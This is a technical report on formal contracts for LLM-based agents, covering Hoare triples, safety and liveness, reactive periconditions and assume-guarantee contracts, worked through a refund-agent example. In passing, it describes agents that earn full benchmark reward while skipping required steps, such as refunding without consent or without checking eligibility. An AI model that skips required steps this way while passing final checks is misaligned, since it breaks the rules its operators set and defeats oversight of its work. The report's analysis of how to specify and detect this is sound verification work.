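# Specifying what a learned agent guarantees during a task and at its end

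## Background: tasks, runs and contracts

A contract for a software component states precisely what the component must do and what it may assume while doing it. Computer scientists developed the basic forms of contract from the late 1960s on, for programs that people wrote line by line. An agent is a component that works on a task over many steps, in which it acts, observes the result, and acts again until the task ends. Its contract can set conditions for the end of the task (final guarantees) and for points before the end (mid-task guarantees). This distinction is easy to overlook in practice because many common ways of specifying and testing software cover only the end.

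The agent follows a *policy*, a rule that determines its next action from what it has observed so far. This report considers policies produced by training. A typical example is a large language model with access to a shop's order system. The agent's *environment* is everything outside the agent that can affect the task.

As an example, a customer-service agent handles refunds under three rules: it may refund a customer only after a supervisor has approved, it may not refund more than a limit (say 50 dollars), and it must send the customer a confirmation after refunding. The *state* at any moment is what the shop's database holds: whether an approval is on file, how much money has been refunded, and whether a confirmation has been sent. An *event* is something that happens and may change the state. This example has three: approve, refund(amount) and confirm. A *run* is the whole sequence of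 events and states that one execution of the task produces, and a *prefix* is the part of a run up to some point. A *predicate* is a true-or-false test of a state, an event or a run.

A request does not always produce an event, because agents often request actions that the environment refuses. *AgentEval* (2026), a method for assessing agents that change stored data, describes a run in which the caller was alice but the agent's request named another party, audit, as the one resolving the matter. The simulated environment refused the request, and the stored state did not change. An evaluator who counts every request as an executed change would record a violation that never happened, while one who reads only the final state would miss that the agent went wrong and recovered. In the refund example, refund(40) means that 40 dollars actually left the shop.

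### Two runs with the same ending

Compare two runs:

- the approve-first run: approve, refund 40, confirm
- the refund-first run: refund 40, approve, confirm

The databases match after two events, and at the end both record an approval, a 40-dollar refund and a sent confirmation. Any predicate on the final state therefore has the same truth value for both runs. The rule "no refund before approval" is a predicate on the run, and the refund-first run breaks it at the first event, before the supervisor has seen the case.

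Final-state checks are nevertheless a standard way to score agents of this kind. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built simulated retail and airline desks where an agent talks to a simulated customer and calls database tools. The agent must follow written house rules, which they call the "policy" (not to be confused with the trained policy). An agent earns full reward if the final database equals the one correct outcome and its messages contain the required information. This check suits the setting because customers phrase the same request in many ways, conversations vary, and comparing two databases is fast and needs no judge. Yao, Shinn and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an agent can earn full reward for a return issued without the customer's explicit consent, which the house rules forbid.

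The gap exists because the tools let an agent skip required steps. Mohammadi (2026) deliberately built the support desk in *trajectory-judge* with a refund tool that pays out even if the agent never checked eligibility, as he says a real payments interface would. When a full-price refund is due, an agent that skips the check leaves the same amount in the database as an agent that makes it, and can send the same reply, so only a rule checker that reads the steps detects the omission.

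Other evaluators now write rules about order in plain language. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which covers voice agents, requires the agent to get the caller's agreement after looking things up and before making a change that costs money or cannot be undone. A summary afterwards does not count. This agreement differs from the refund agent's *confirm*, which is the message sent after the change. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a flight rebooking in which the agent reads the booking, quotes a 50-dollar fee, waits for a yes, and writes the new date. The audit question about consent applies at the moment of the write, and a separate question, whether the closing message states the fee correctly, applies at the end. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes an airline run that got full marks from τ-bench's successor, although the agent skipped the expected step of fetching the reservation again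 after cancelling it.

A database designer could make the two refund runs distinguishable by adding timestamps, or a flag that is set when money leaves without an approval. A final check would then also reject the refund-first run, but only after the money had left. So state predicates can in principle capture the order rule, provided that someone foresaw the rule and stored the history it needs.

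### Preconditions and postconditions

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the oldest form of contract, the triple P{Q}R. It means that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when Q completes. For the refund agent, both runs satisfy the triple in which P is "no money has gone out on this order" and R is "an approval is on file, at most 50 dollars have gone out, and a confirmation has gone out".

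Hoare's logic does reach inside a program, but only in the proof. An agent's outer program is a loop: while the task is open, ask the policy for an action and carry it out. His rule for loops uses an assertion that every pass through the loop preserves:

if P ∧ B {S} P, then P {while B do S} ¬B ∧ P

"Any refund on record has an approval on record" would serve as such an assertion, and in this example it amounts to the order rule. But P appears in the conclusion of the loop rule only as a condition before the loop starts and after it exits. A different program could replace the loop and satisfy the same triple without keeping the assertion true in between.

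Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, used triples to divide responsibility between pieces of software. His example is a courier in Paris who must deliver a parcel within four hours if the client hands over one of at most 5 kilograms and pays 100 francs. Each side's obligation benefits the other, and the courier need not deliver an overweight parcel. In his programming language Eiffel, a routine has a *require* clause (the precondition) and an *ensure* clause (the postcondition). A broken precondition means the caller has a bug, while a broken postcondition means the routine has one.

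Contracts on individual tools can express some mid-task rules. If the refund tool's *require* clause is "approved, and total at most 50", the refund-first run breaks a precondition at its first event, and the agent is at fault as the caller. This approach has two limits. First, Meyer argued that a routine should not test its own precondition again in its body, because the caller is already responsible for it, but relying on the caller is reasonable only if somebody wrote it with the clause in mind. Second, preconditions cannot capture the duty to confirm, because an agent that never sends a confirmation never makes the call to which a precondition would apply.

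Triples were enough for programs that take an input, compute and stop. If nobody sees or depends on anything before the output, a user needs only conditions on the output. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, pointed out that this approach ignored operating systems and real-time programs, for which halting is abnormal. He proposed to specify them by invariance (a condition holds throughout the execution) and eventuality (whenever one situation arises, another follows at some later time), as in "the system grants every request". Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, call such programs reactive because their job is to keep interacting with their environment. Their specifications must therefore describe the sequence of states or events rather than a final result. The refund agent has features of both kinds of program. Each of its tasks is supposed to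 end, but it deals with people throughout and can pay out money long before the end.

Runs that never end pose a harsher problem. A Hoare triple guarantees its postcondition only if the program terminates. Woodcock and Cavalcanti show in *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming* that, under the reading of loops that makes Hoare's loop rule easy to prove, a loop that runs forever satisfies every triple. An agent that pays out 500 dollars and then keeps asking for the order number without ever closing the case therefore meets the contract above. The usual fix is a stronger pair, which they call a *design*. It requires that a program started in a state satisfying the precondition will terminate and satisfy the postcondition. This rules out the endless agent but still places no conditions on the time before termination. For that period, Foster, Cavalcanti and colleagues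 (2017), in *Unifying Theories of Reactive Design Contracts*, add a third predicate, the pericondition, which applies while a program is waiting for its environment.

### Safety and liveness

Conditions on whole runs come in two basic sorts. Informally, a *safety* property is that some bad thing never happens ("never refund above the limit"), and a *liveness* property is that some good thing eventually happens ("eventually confirm"). Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made both exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states, and extend one that ends by repeating its last state forever. A property P is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions lie in the set. Write σᵢ for the first i states of σ. Then:

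- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every infinite continuation β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite sequence α, there is an infinite continuation β such that αβ is in P.

In any run that breaks the limit, the total paid out exceeds 50 dollars at some point. The prefix up to that point is the σᵢ of the definition, because no continuation can undo the violation. Even if the agent recovers the money one step later, the run still contains the excessive refund. "Eventually confirm" is a liveness property, because appending a confirmation to any prefix, even one with a 500-dollar refund, makes the property hold.

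Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A contract usually needs both. Manna and Pnueli warn against omitting either one, since a rule that two processes never use a resource at the same time is satisfied if neither ever uses it. Similarly, an agent that never does anything stays within the refund limit.

It is tempting to equate mid-task guarantees with safety and final guarantees with liveness. The pairs cut across each other:

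| | Safety | Liveness |
|---|---|---|
| On the way | No refund before approval | Every refund is eventually followed by a confirmation |
| At the end | If the task ends, an approval is on file and at most 50 dollars have gone out | The task ends |

The bottom-left entry is an ordinary postcondition with Hoare's proviso that it must hold only if the program terminates. Alpern and Schneider classify this as a safety property because the bad thing is stopping in a wrong state, and anyone who sees the program stop there has seen the violation.

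The top-right entry is harder to check. After the prefix (approve, refund 40), the agent owes a confirmation during the task, while the customer is waiting, so this is a mid-task duty by any reasonable reading. But the prefix does not refute it, even with a hundred further messages added. The next event could still be the confirmation, so an observer can report only that the duty is open.

This changes if the observer can see the end. We can add an event *close*, after which the agent can do nothing more, and require a confirmation before it. This has the form of what Alpern and Schneider call an "until" property: a confirmation eventually comes, and no event before it is a *close*. The property splits into a safety part (the case does not close unconfirmed), which a prefix ending in *close* can refute, and a liveness part (a confirmation comes at some time), which no prefix can refute. A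 property with a deadline, such as "confirm within two events of the refund", is purely a safety property, but somebody has to choose the number and defend it.

### When nobody wrote the component

Hoare opened his paper by claiming that one can in principle deduce every property of a program from its text. This formally applies to a trained policy too, since its weights and the code that runs them are a kind of text. In practice, a trained policy differs from a handwritten program. Meyer could ask programmers to treat software as "implementations meant to satisfy well-understood specifications" because they had the specification at hand while writing the code. Nobody wrote a language model's weights from the rule about approvals, and no line in them corresponds to it.

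This undercuts the standard way to prove a safety property, which Manna and Pnueli describe as showing that the property holds at the start and that each action of the program preserves it. In a hand-written refund routine, one can find the few statements that pay out money and check that each runs only after a test for approval. Mohammadi's testbed contains such a component, a fixed script of six steps that verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the rules, checks eligibility, refunds or escalates, and replies. He could test it on every case he generated and find no violation. A trained policy with access to the refund tool can issue a refund at any step, and whether it does depends on arithmetic over the weights and everything in the conversation so far. Developers do put the house rules into the model's instructions, as Yao and colleagues did, but this makes the rules part of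 the policy's input and doesn't ensure that its output will follow them.

So one has to check the contract against the policy's behaviour, which is easier to obtain, or against its weights. *Willful Disobedience* presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and compares them with recorded runs. But a property holds for a program only if *all* its possible runs have it, and Yao and colleagues found that the same task with the same instructions produces different conversations from one trial to the next. Recorded runs can therefore refute the order rule for that policy, if one of them refunds before approving, but even a thousand that approve first do not prove it. If a recording ends while the case is still open, it does not show whether even that run fulfils the duty to confirm. A claim about every run needs an argument from the weights, or a barrier between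 the policy and the refund tool that works whatever the policy outputs.

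## Reactive contracts: separate conditions for waiting and for finishing

With a pericondition added, a contract has three parts, which Foster and colleagues write as [P ⊢ Q | R], where P is the precondition, Q the pericondition and R the postcondition. Their theory is part of Unifying Theories of Programming, a framework by Hoare and He that treats a program as a predicate on what an observer can record before and after it runs. For example, the assignment x := x + 1 is the predicate x′ = x + 1 ∧ y′ = y, where the prime marks a variable's later value and y stands for all the other variables. A contract is a predicate on the same variables, so a program meets a contract if the program's predicate implies the contract's.

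Earlier contracts in this framework covered interacting programs, but their single guarantee mixed the conditions for waiting with the conditions for finishing. Canham and Woodcock were the first to separate the two, and Foster and his co-authors generalised their triple.

### Phases, flags and variables

A component passes through up to three phases, though many reactive programs never reach the third. Before it starts, it waits for its predecessor to terminate and contributes nothing observable. During intermediate execution, it exchanges events with its environment and updates its own state, which stays hidden from its successor. On termination, it stops interacting, reveals its final state and lets the successor begin.

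Two flags describe the component's state. ok′ is false if the component has *diverged*, which covers erroneous behaviour such as running internally forever without communicating. wait′ is true if the component has paused for its environment. If both are true, the component is waiting, or *quiescent*. If ok′ is true and wait′ is false, it has terminated. The undashed flags ok and wait give the same information about the predecessor. The refund agent is quiescent while it waits for the supervisor's approval, for the payment system to carry out a refund, or for the mail system to take the confirmation.

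The core of the definition is one formula:

(ok ∧ P) ⇒ (ok′ ∧ (Q if wait′, otherwise R))

If the predecessor has not diverged and the precondition holds, then the component does not diverge, Q holds whenever it is waiting, and R holds if it has terminated. The formula has the same shape as a design, the older contract that requires a program to terminate. But ok′, which records termination in a design, here records only that the program has not diverged, so a reactive contract does not require the program to terminate.

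Every component must also meet three conditions. Its trace can only grow, so it cannot undo an event. It can constrain only the events since it started, and it does nothing while its predecessor is still waiting.

| Part | When it applies | What it may mention |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | From the start | Initial state st, trace tt |
| Pericondition | While the component is waiting | st, tt, refused events ref′ |
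| Postcondition | Once the component has terminated | st, tt, final state st′ |

The trace tt is the sequence of events since the component started. The set ref′ contains the events that a waiting component refuses, so "a ∉ ref′" means the component is ready for a.

A precondition can restrict the environment's events as well as the initial state. Foster and colleagues' main example is a system of cash cards that transfer money to one another. Their payment program assumes that every valid request names a receiving card that exists. Once a trace breaks a precondition, every extension of that trace must break it too, and the contract guarantees nothing from then on, even if the task is only half done.

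### An event, Skip and Stop

Three small programs show how the parts work together. They come from Circus, a modelling language for communicating processes that also have variables:

- a → Skip is [true ⊢ tt = ⟨⟩ ∧ a ∉ ref′ | tt = ⟨a⟩ ∧ st′ = st]
- Skip is [true ⊢ false | tt = ⟨⟩ ∧ st′ = st]
- Stop is [true ⊢ tt = ⟨⟩ | false]

The program a → Skip waits for the event a and then terminates. While it waits, its trace is empty (⟨⟩) and it does not refuse a. Once it has terminated, a has happened and the state is unchanged.

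Skip terminates immediately. Its pericondition is false, which no observation satisfies, so Skip can never be observed waiting. Stop is a deadlock. It waits forever with an empty trace, and it may refuse every event because its pericondition does not restrict ref′. Its postcondition is false, so it never terminates.

An assignment changes the state without pausing, so it has no waiting observations. *Calculational Verification of Reactive Programs with Reactive Relations and Kleene Algebra* (Foster, Ye and colleagues, 2018) therefore gives it a false pericondition, as it does Skip.

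### The refund agent's contract

In this theory, an event happens only when both sides take part. The event *approve* involves the agent and the supervisor, and *refund(n)* involves the agent and the payment system. A refund that the payment system refuses therefore never appears in the trace.

The component here is the agent together with its case record, which has a variable *paid* for the amount paid out so far. Three abbreviations keep the contract short:

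- Ordered(tt): every refund in tt has an *approve* somewhere before it in tt
- Total(tt): the sum of all refunds in tt
- Owed(tt): tt contains a refund with no *confirm* after it

The contract is then:

- Precondition: paid = 0
- Pericondition: Ordered(tt) ∧ Total(tt) ≤ 50 ∧ (Owed(tt) ⇒ confirm ∉ ref′)
- Postcondition: Ordered(tt) ∧ Total(tt) ≤ 50 ∧ ¬Owed(tt) ∧ paid′ = Total(tt)

When the task ends, no confirmation may be outstanding. During the task, one may be, but the agent must be ready to send it whenever it is waiting. Similarly, in the cash-card example, if the last event is a payment request and the sender's balance covers it, the component must not refuse to accept the payment.

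In the approve-first run, the agent waits three times. At the start, the trace is empty, so every clause of the pericondition holds trivially. After the approval, the agent waits for the payment system with the trace ⟨approve⟩, which satisfies the pericondition because it contains no refund. After the refund, the trace is ⟨approve, refund(40)⟩. The refund follows an approval and the total is 40. A confirmation is outstanding, but the pericondition allows this because the agent is waiting to send it. Once the mail system has taken the confirmation, the agent terminates with paid′ = 40, and the postcondition holds.

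In the refund-first run, the agent first waits for the payment system, again with an empty trace. It next waits for the supervisor, with the trace ⟨refund(40)⟩. Ordered(tt) is false, so the run breaks the pericondition before the supervisor has done anything. If the agent also refuses to send the confirmation until the supervisor has answered, it breaks the third clause.

### Refinement as three proof obligations

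A contract is useful for proof if one can compare it with an implementation part by part. Foster and colleagues prove that this is possible. Their refinement theorem states that [P₁ ⊢ P₂ | P₃] ⊑ [Q₁ ⊢ Q₂ | Q₃], where ⊑ reads "is refined by", holds exactly when

1. P₁ ⇒ Q₁
2. P₁ ∧ Q₂ ⇒ P₂
3. P₁ ∧ Q₃ ⇒ P₃

The implementation may assume less than the specification. Wherever the specification's precondition holds, the implementation must guarantee at least as much as the specification does while waiting and when it finishes.

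Take a fixed script that waits for approval, refunds 40 dollars, records the payment and confirms:

approve → refund(40) → (paid := paid + 40 ; confirm → Skip)

Its precondition is true. Its pericondition lists its three waiting points:

- tt = ⟨⟩ ∧ approve ∉ ref′, or
- tt = ⟨approve⟩ ∧ refund(40) ∉ ref′, or
- tt = ⟨approve, refund(40)⟩ ∧ confirm ∉ ref′

Its postcondition is tt = ⟨approve, refund(40), confirm⟩ ∧ paid′ = paid + 40.

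The first obligation, paid = 0 ⇒ true, is immediate. The second requires each of the three waiting points to satisfy the specification's pericondition. No refund has occurred at the first two. At the third, the refund comes after the approval, the total is 40, and the script does not refuse *confirm*. For the third obligation, the final trace is in order, totals 40 and ends with the confirmation. This obligation also requires paid′ to equal Total(tt). The script guarantees only that paid′ = paid + 40, so this step needs the assumption that paid was 0 at the start.

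Foster's group automated this procedure in Isabelle/UTP, an extension of the proof assistant Isabelle. A proof routine calculates the program's triple, splits the claim into the three obligations, and passes each one to Isabelle's general-purpose provers. The triple describes observations with formulas instead of listing states, so the method can handle very large or infinite state spaces, such as accounts that may hold any whole number. The group also checked the theory's own theorems in Isabelle/UTP. They call the tool a prototype and say it still needs more substantial case studies than the cash cards.

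Calculating a triple requires a program built from operators with known contracts. A trained policy does not come in that form, although researchers have given neural networks a semantics of this kind. Recorded runs of a policy contain only some of its waiting and final observations, so they can refute the second or third obligation but cannot prove either.

### "Final" depends on where the task ends

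The script's triple above follows from the triples of its parts. For two components that run one after the other, Foster and colleagues prove the law

[P₁ ⊢ P₂ | P₃] ; [Q₁ ⊢ Q₂ | Q₃] = [P₁ ∧ (P₃ wlp Q₁) ⊢ P₂ ∨ (P₃ ; Q₂) | P₃ ; Q₃]

The expression P₃ wlp Q₁ ("weakest liberal precondition") is the condition under which the first component, however it terminates, leaves the second one's precondition true. The new pericondition covers the case where the first component is waiting and the case where it has terminated and the second is waiting, having started from the state the first left. The new postcondition requires both to have terminated.

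Suppose the shop divides a refund into an approval phase and a payment phase. The postcondition of the approval phase is tt = ⟨approve⟩ ∧ approved′ ∧ paid′ = paid, where *approved* is a flag in the case record. For that phase, an approval on file is a final guarantee. In the combined task, the same postcondition is the P₃ in P₃ ; Q₂, so it helps describe what holds while the agent waits for the payment system. The agent's behaviour is the same, but the approval is now part of a mid-task guarantee because the task also includes the payment phase.

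The order rule must also change when the boundary moves. A component can constrain only the events since its own start, so the payment phase's trace is ⟨refund(40), confirm⟩, without the approval, and Ordered(tt) is false. The payment phase's contract needs the precondition *approved* instead, and under the law, the approval phase must establish it. The order rule becomes a condition on the state at the handover, which works only if the case record can store the approval.

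The shift goes furthest in an agent that handles one case after another without end. If handling a case always contributes at least one event, then by the group's law for endless loops, the whole agent's pericondition is that it has completed some number of cases, each satisfying the postcondition for a single case, and is now waiting within another. Its postcondition is the predicate false, because it never finishes. Everything guaranteed about a completed case is therefore part of what the agent guarantees while it waits.

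Within one case, the agent is also a loop. For loops, Foster, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Verification of Reactive and Concurrent Programs by Calculation*, give a rule whose conclusion, unlike that of Hoare's loop rule, also covers the time before the loop exits. To prove that a loop meets [I₁ ⊢ I₂ | I₃], one shows that

- every completed pass adds at least one event;
- under I₁, no number of passes leads to a pass whose precondition is false;
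- I₂ holds whenever a first pass is waiting, and it still holds if one puts a completed pass in front of an observation that satisfies it;
- I₃ holds if the loop exits at once, and it likewise survives an extra pass in front.

The assertion I₂ appears in the conclusion as the loop's pericondition, so another program that replaces the loop must respect it too.

As an I₂ for the refund agent, Ordered(tt) is too weak because it does not use the case record, and too strong because it wrongly rejects a pass that makes a refund based on an approval from an earlier pass. A version that works is "if *approved* was false at the start, every refund in tt comes after an *approve* in tt". The limit can be written as paid + Total(tt) ≤ 50. Both conditions combine what the record contained at the start with what has happened since.

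### What the pericondition adds to a postcondition

The postcondition can refer to the whole trace, so it can express the order rule by itself. The refund contract includes Ordered(tt) in its postcondition too, so the refund-first run would fail the postcondition on termination. A postcondition on traces would be enough to separate the two example runs if every run ended and nobody needed a verdict earlier.

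The difference appears in runs that have not ended. An agent that refunds 500 dollars and then deadlocks, refund(500) → Stop, meets any postcondition because it never terminates. But it breaks the pericondition, because it is waiting with the trace ⟨refund(500)⟩. The same applies to a case that stays open for weeks because the customer does not reply.

The pericondition can therefore describe no more about past events than the postcondition can. It applies the same kind of condition to more observations. However, only the pericondition may mention ref′, so it can include conditions such as "the agent is ready to confirm", which describe a component that is still running and have no counterpart after termination.

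### State that stays hidden while the agent waits

The pericondition may mention the initial state but not the current one. In Foster and colleagues' cash-card example, a program that receives a valid payment request debits one card, credits the other, and then waits to announce that it has accepted the payment. An observer cannot see the new balances until the program terminates. Foster and colleagues therefore put the rule "no card with a non-negative balance may end up overdrawn" into the postcondition and left the pericondition as true. A faulty program that overdrew a card, waited to announce the payment, and restored the balance before terminating would satisfy that contract.

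The theory deliberately hides the current state in waiting observations. When a component offers its environment a choice between two branches, the theory conjoins the waiting observations of both, because neither branch has been chosen yet. If the state were visible, and one branch had internally set x to 1 while the other had set it to 2, the result would be the unsatisfiable condition x′ = 1 ∧ x′ = 2. Hiding the state avoids this contradiction. It also allows a proof to move an assignment past an event, provided the assigned value is substituted into the event.

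Because the theory hides the state of a waiting program, it cannot represent one kind of interruption. McEwan designed an operator in which an interrupting program takes over the current state of the program it interrupts. If the first program sets x to 5 and waits, and the interrupting program doubles x, the result is 10. A supervisor who takes over a half-finished case and continues from the amounts already on record would be such an interruption. Isabelle/UTP also supports an older version of the theory in which waiting components reveal their state. That version allows such takeovers but lacks the simpler laws.

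A less drastic remedy is to report the relevant state through events. The refund contract already does this for money, because each refund is an event and Total(tt) adds them up. The limit therefore holds at every waiting point, even though *paid* is invisible there. Often the relevant state lies outside the component. If the shop's database belongs to the environment, as it does in τ-bench, every write by the agent is an exchange with the environment and can be modelled as an event. This does not cover the agent's internal state, or tools that do several things in one call. If a single call pays out 500 dollars and takes 460 back, and the model records it as refund(40), no condition on the trace can detect the 500-dollar payment.

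### Waiting points and the steps between them

Even a pericondition that could mention the state would not cover what happens between two waiting points. The cash-card program debits and credits in two separate assignments. Between them, the balances add up to less than before, which breaks the rule that a payment must preserve the total. The program does not wait there, so no pericondition applies.

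Jones's rely-guarantee method, an older technique for programs that share variables, is stricter in this respect. It attaches a guarantee to each atomic step of a program, and a "rely" condition that limits what each step of the other programs may do to the shared variables. Foster and colleagues say that their pericondition broadly corresponds to Jones's guarantee. But a condition on every step would reject the cash-card program for its brief imbalance, which a condition on waiting points allows. The better choice depends on whether anyone else can read or use the balances during that imbalance.

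Events are easier to cover than internal steps. A program built from event prefixes waits before each event, so every proper prefix of its trace appears in some waiting observation, but the complete trace may appear only in the final observation. An agent that refunds 40 dollars without approval and terminates immediately is never waiting with that refund in its trace, so the pericondition does not catch it. The refund contract therefore states the order rule and the limit in both the pericondition and the postcondition.

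Even the coverage of prefixes depends on how the implementation's triple was constructed. A triple can wait only with an empty trace and terminate with ⟨refund(40), approve, confirm⟩, as if the three events came in a single burst. If the specification's postcondition mentions only the final state, this triple refines the specification, although any real agent that produces those events in that order would have to pause after the refund. Foster and colleagues warn in their 2020 paper that refinement does not guarantee that every prefix of a trace is itself an observation. One has to check this separately or build the program only from operators that ensure it. A handwritten triple that summarises a trained agent's behaviour needs the separate check.

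A language model with tools is at a waiting point when it has called a tool or sent a message and needs a reply. These points include every moment at which it can affect the shop. The pericondition does not constrain the model's reasoning between calls, because that is internal activity.

### The missing promise to finish

A component that never terminates meets every postcondition, so the third proof obligation does not guarantee termination. As Foster and colleagues note, a contract for a non-terminating program can refine one for a terminating program. For example, Stop refines the refund contract because it waits with an empty trace, which breaks no rule, and has no final observations. *Miracle*, [true ⊢ false | false], has no observations of either kind, so it refines every contract. No real program behaves like this, and an extra feasibility condition can exclude it.

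Deadlock is also easy to exclude. The contract for deadlock freedom is [true ⊢ ∃e • e ∉ ref′ | true], which requires a waiting component to be ready for at least one event. If the refund contract's pericondition includes this clause, Stop no longer meets the contract. An agent that runs forever in silence, never calling a tool, also fails it, because endless internal activity is divergence, which the contract rules out wherever its precondition holds. In the 2020 paper, a loop that only increases a variable equals *Chaos*, the contract that guarantees nothing.

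None of these conditions rules out an agent that keeps asking the customer for the order number. Each question is an event, so the agent neither deadlocks nor diverges. A limit in the pericondition, such as "tt contains fewer than 20 events", can prevent this. Together with deadlock freedom and feasibility, the limit forces the agent to finish if its environment keeps taking part. An agent waiting after its nineteenth event must be ready for another. After that event, it may neither wait again nor diverge, so it must terminate. If the supervisor never answers, the contract still allows the agent to wait indefinitely.

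A triple cannot guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows a refund unless it limits the number of messages between them. Suppose the shop allows any number of messages, as long as the confirmation eventually comes. For every number k, its triple must then accept an agent that exchanges k messages and confirms. Now consider an agent that exchanges messages forever. After k messages, it is waiting for the next one, with the same trace and refusals as the acceptable agent that will confirm after k + 1. Every waiting observation of the endless agent is therefore also an observation of some acceptable agent, and the endless agent has no final observations. Because refinement checks observations one at a time, any triple that accepts all the agents that eventually confirm also accepts the one that never does.

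The argument depends on traces being finite, which this theory requires. Foster and colleagues allow traces other than sequences of events, such as continuous ones, but their axioms require that if x followed by y equals x followed by z, then y equals z. An infinite sequence x violates this because appending anything to it leaves it unchanged, even when y and z differ. A contract that requires a confirmation eventually, with no deadline, has to refer to complete runs, including infinite ones.

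## Assume-guarantee contracts over whole runs

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair (A, G) of sets of complete runs. A contains the runs in which the environment satisfies the contract's assumptions, and G contains the runs in which the component meets its guarantees. Engineers developed these contracts for cars, aircraft and other products whose parts come from different suppliers. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back to Hoare's triples and Meyer's contracts.

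### Environments and implementations

The definitions start from the set of all possible runs. In the version that Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2015), in *Contract Theories*, present, a run may be finite or infinite. A component is the set of runs that it can take part in. Two components working together can produce only the runs that both allow, so their combination is the intersection of the two sets. For a contract (A, G):

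- A component E is an *environment* of the contract if E ⊆ A.
- A component M is an *implementation* if M ∩ E ⊆ G for every environment E.
- The contract is *compatible* if it has an environment, and *consistent* if it has an implementation.

Since A is the largest environment, the second condition reduces to M ∩ A ⊆ G. This is equivalent to M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A contains all runs outside A.

For the refund agent, let A contain the runs that start with a case record showing no earlier payment. Let G contain the runs in which no refund precedes the approval, refunds total at most 50 dollars, and a confirmation follows every refund. An agent that obeys these rules on orders with no earlier payment, but pays out freely on other orders, still implements the contract because the contract only restricts runs in A.

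This contract excludes an agent that pays a proper refund and then exchanges messages forever without confirming, which no reactive triple could do. The agent's infinite run is in A but outside G, so the agent does not implement the contract, even though an observer would never see the violation.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) apply these contracts to language-model agents in a system called ContrAgent. They write compatibility as A ≠ ∅ and consistency as G ∪ ¬A ≠ ∅. The consistency test can miss contradictory guarantees. If someone adds a duty to refund 80 dollars to the refund contract, which has a limit of 50, G becomes empty, but the contract still passes because the runs with an earlier payment lie in ¬A. ContrAgent therefore also checks whether any single run could satisfy all the assumptions and guarantees in its library,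 and in this example none can.

A contract may pass both tests and still be impossible for any real agent to meet. If G requires an approval in every run, the set of runs in which the supervisor approves formally counts as an implementation, but an agent cannot make a supervisor approve. Benveniste and colleagues stipulate that components cannot constrain their environment, but their simplified version of assume-guarantee contracts does not distinguish a component's inputs from its outputs, so the definitions above do not rule out such an implementation.

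### Refinement and combination

Different pairs can define the same contract, because replacing G by G ∪ ¬A changes neither the environments nor the implementations. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) calls the result the contract's canonical form, and others call it *saturated*. For saturated contracts, (A′, G′) refines (A, G) if A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G.

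Without saturation, this comparison can mislead. Suppose one contract assumes a fresh order and guarantees a total of at most 50 dollars, while another assumes nothing and guarantees "if the order was fresh, the total is at most 50". They have the same implementations, and the second accepts more environments, so it can replace the first. But its guarantee is the larger set, and a direct comparison would reject the replacement. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for calculating with contracts, builds saturation into the condition:

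A ⊆ A′ and G′ ∪ ¬A′ ⊆ G ∪ ¬A

If the first inclusion, A ⊆ A′, holds, the second reduces to A ∩ G′ ⊆ G. Refining a reactive contract required three proofs, about preconditions, waiting and finishing. Here the proof about preconditions becomes A ⊆ A′, and the other two combine into A ∩ G′ ⊆ G.

Contracts for separate parts combine by *composition*. For two saturated contracts, it is

((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

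*Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) describes the composition of contracts as the strongest contract that a system satisfies whenever its parts satisfy theirs. Suppose an approval service guarantees that only entitled supervisors approve refunds. The agent's contract assumes this and guarantees that every refund follows an approval by an entitled supervisor. Because the service guarantees what the agent's contract assumes, the composition's assumption is the set of all runs, which means it requires nothing from outside. Circular cases, in which each part relies on the other's guarantee, need extra conditions.

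The *quotient* solves the reverse problem. Given a target for the whole system and the contract of an existing part, it is the least demanding contract for the missing part. Benveniste and colleagues stated in 2015 that assume-guarantee contracts have no quotient, but Incer and colleagues give a formula for it:

(A ∩ G′, (G ∩ A′) ∪ ¬(A ∩ G′))

Here (A, G) is the target and (A′, G′) is the existing part. If the target is "every refund follows an approval by an entitled supervisor" and the approval service already exists, the formula yields the agent's contract from the previous example. The agent may assume that all approvals come from entitled supervisors, and it must issue refunds only after an approval.

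When several departments write rules for the same agent, there are two ways to combine them. *Conjunction*, (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂) for saturated contracts, requires the agent to meet each contract whenever its assumption holds. *Merging* requires nothing of the agent unless both assumptions hold. Suppose the finance department sets a refund limit, assuming that the payment system reports payouts correctly, and customer service requires a confirmation, assuming that the mail system works. Under conjunction, a mail outage cancels only the duty to confirm, but under merging it also cancels the refund limit. ContrAgent checks each contract separately, which for the agent amounts to conjunction.

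### Why the pair draws no line between mid-task and final

The pair (A, G) separates the environment's responsibilities from the component's, but it does not separate rules for every step from rules for the end. Both kinds of rule are expressed as sets of runs. A component that must obey one of each has to stay within their intersection, which is a single set from which the two rules cannot be recovered.

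For runs that end, the refund limit is the same contract whether it applies throughout the run or only at the end. Let *total* be the sum of all refunds so far. One version requires total ≤ 50 at every point, and the other requires it only at the end. Because the total never falls, the same runs meet both requirements, so G is the same set. If the total also subtracted money that the shop takes back, it could fall, and the contracts would differ. A run that pays out 500 dollars and then recovers 460 would meet only the second.

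In a reactive triple, by contrast, moving the limit from the pericondition to the postcondition changes the contract, because the agent that overpays and then deadlocks now satisfies it.

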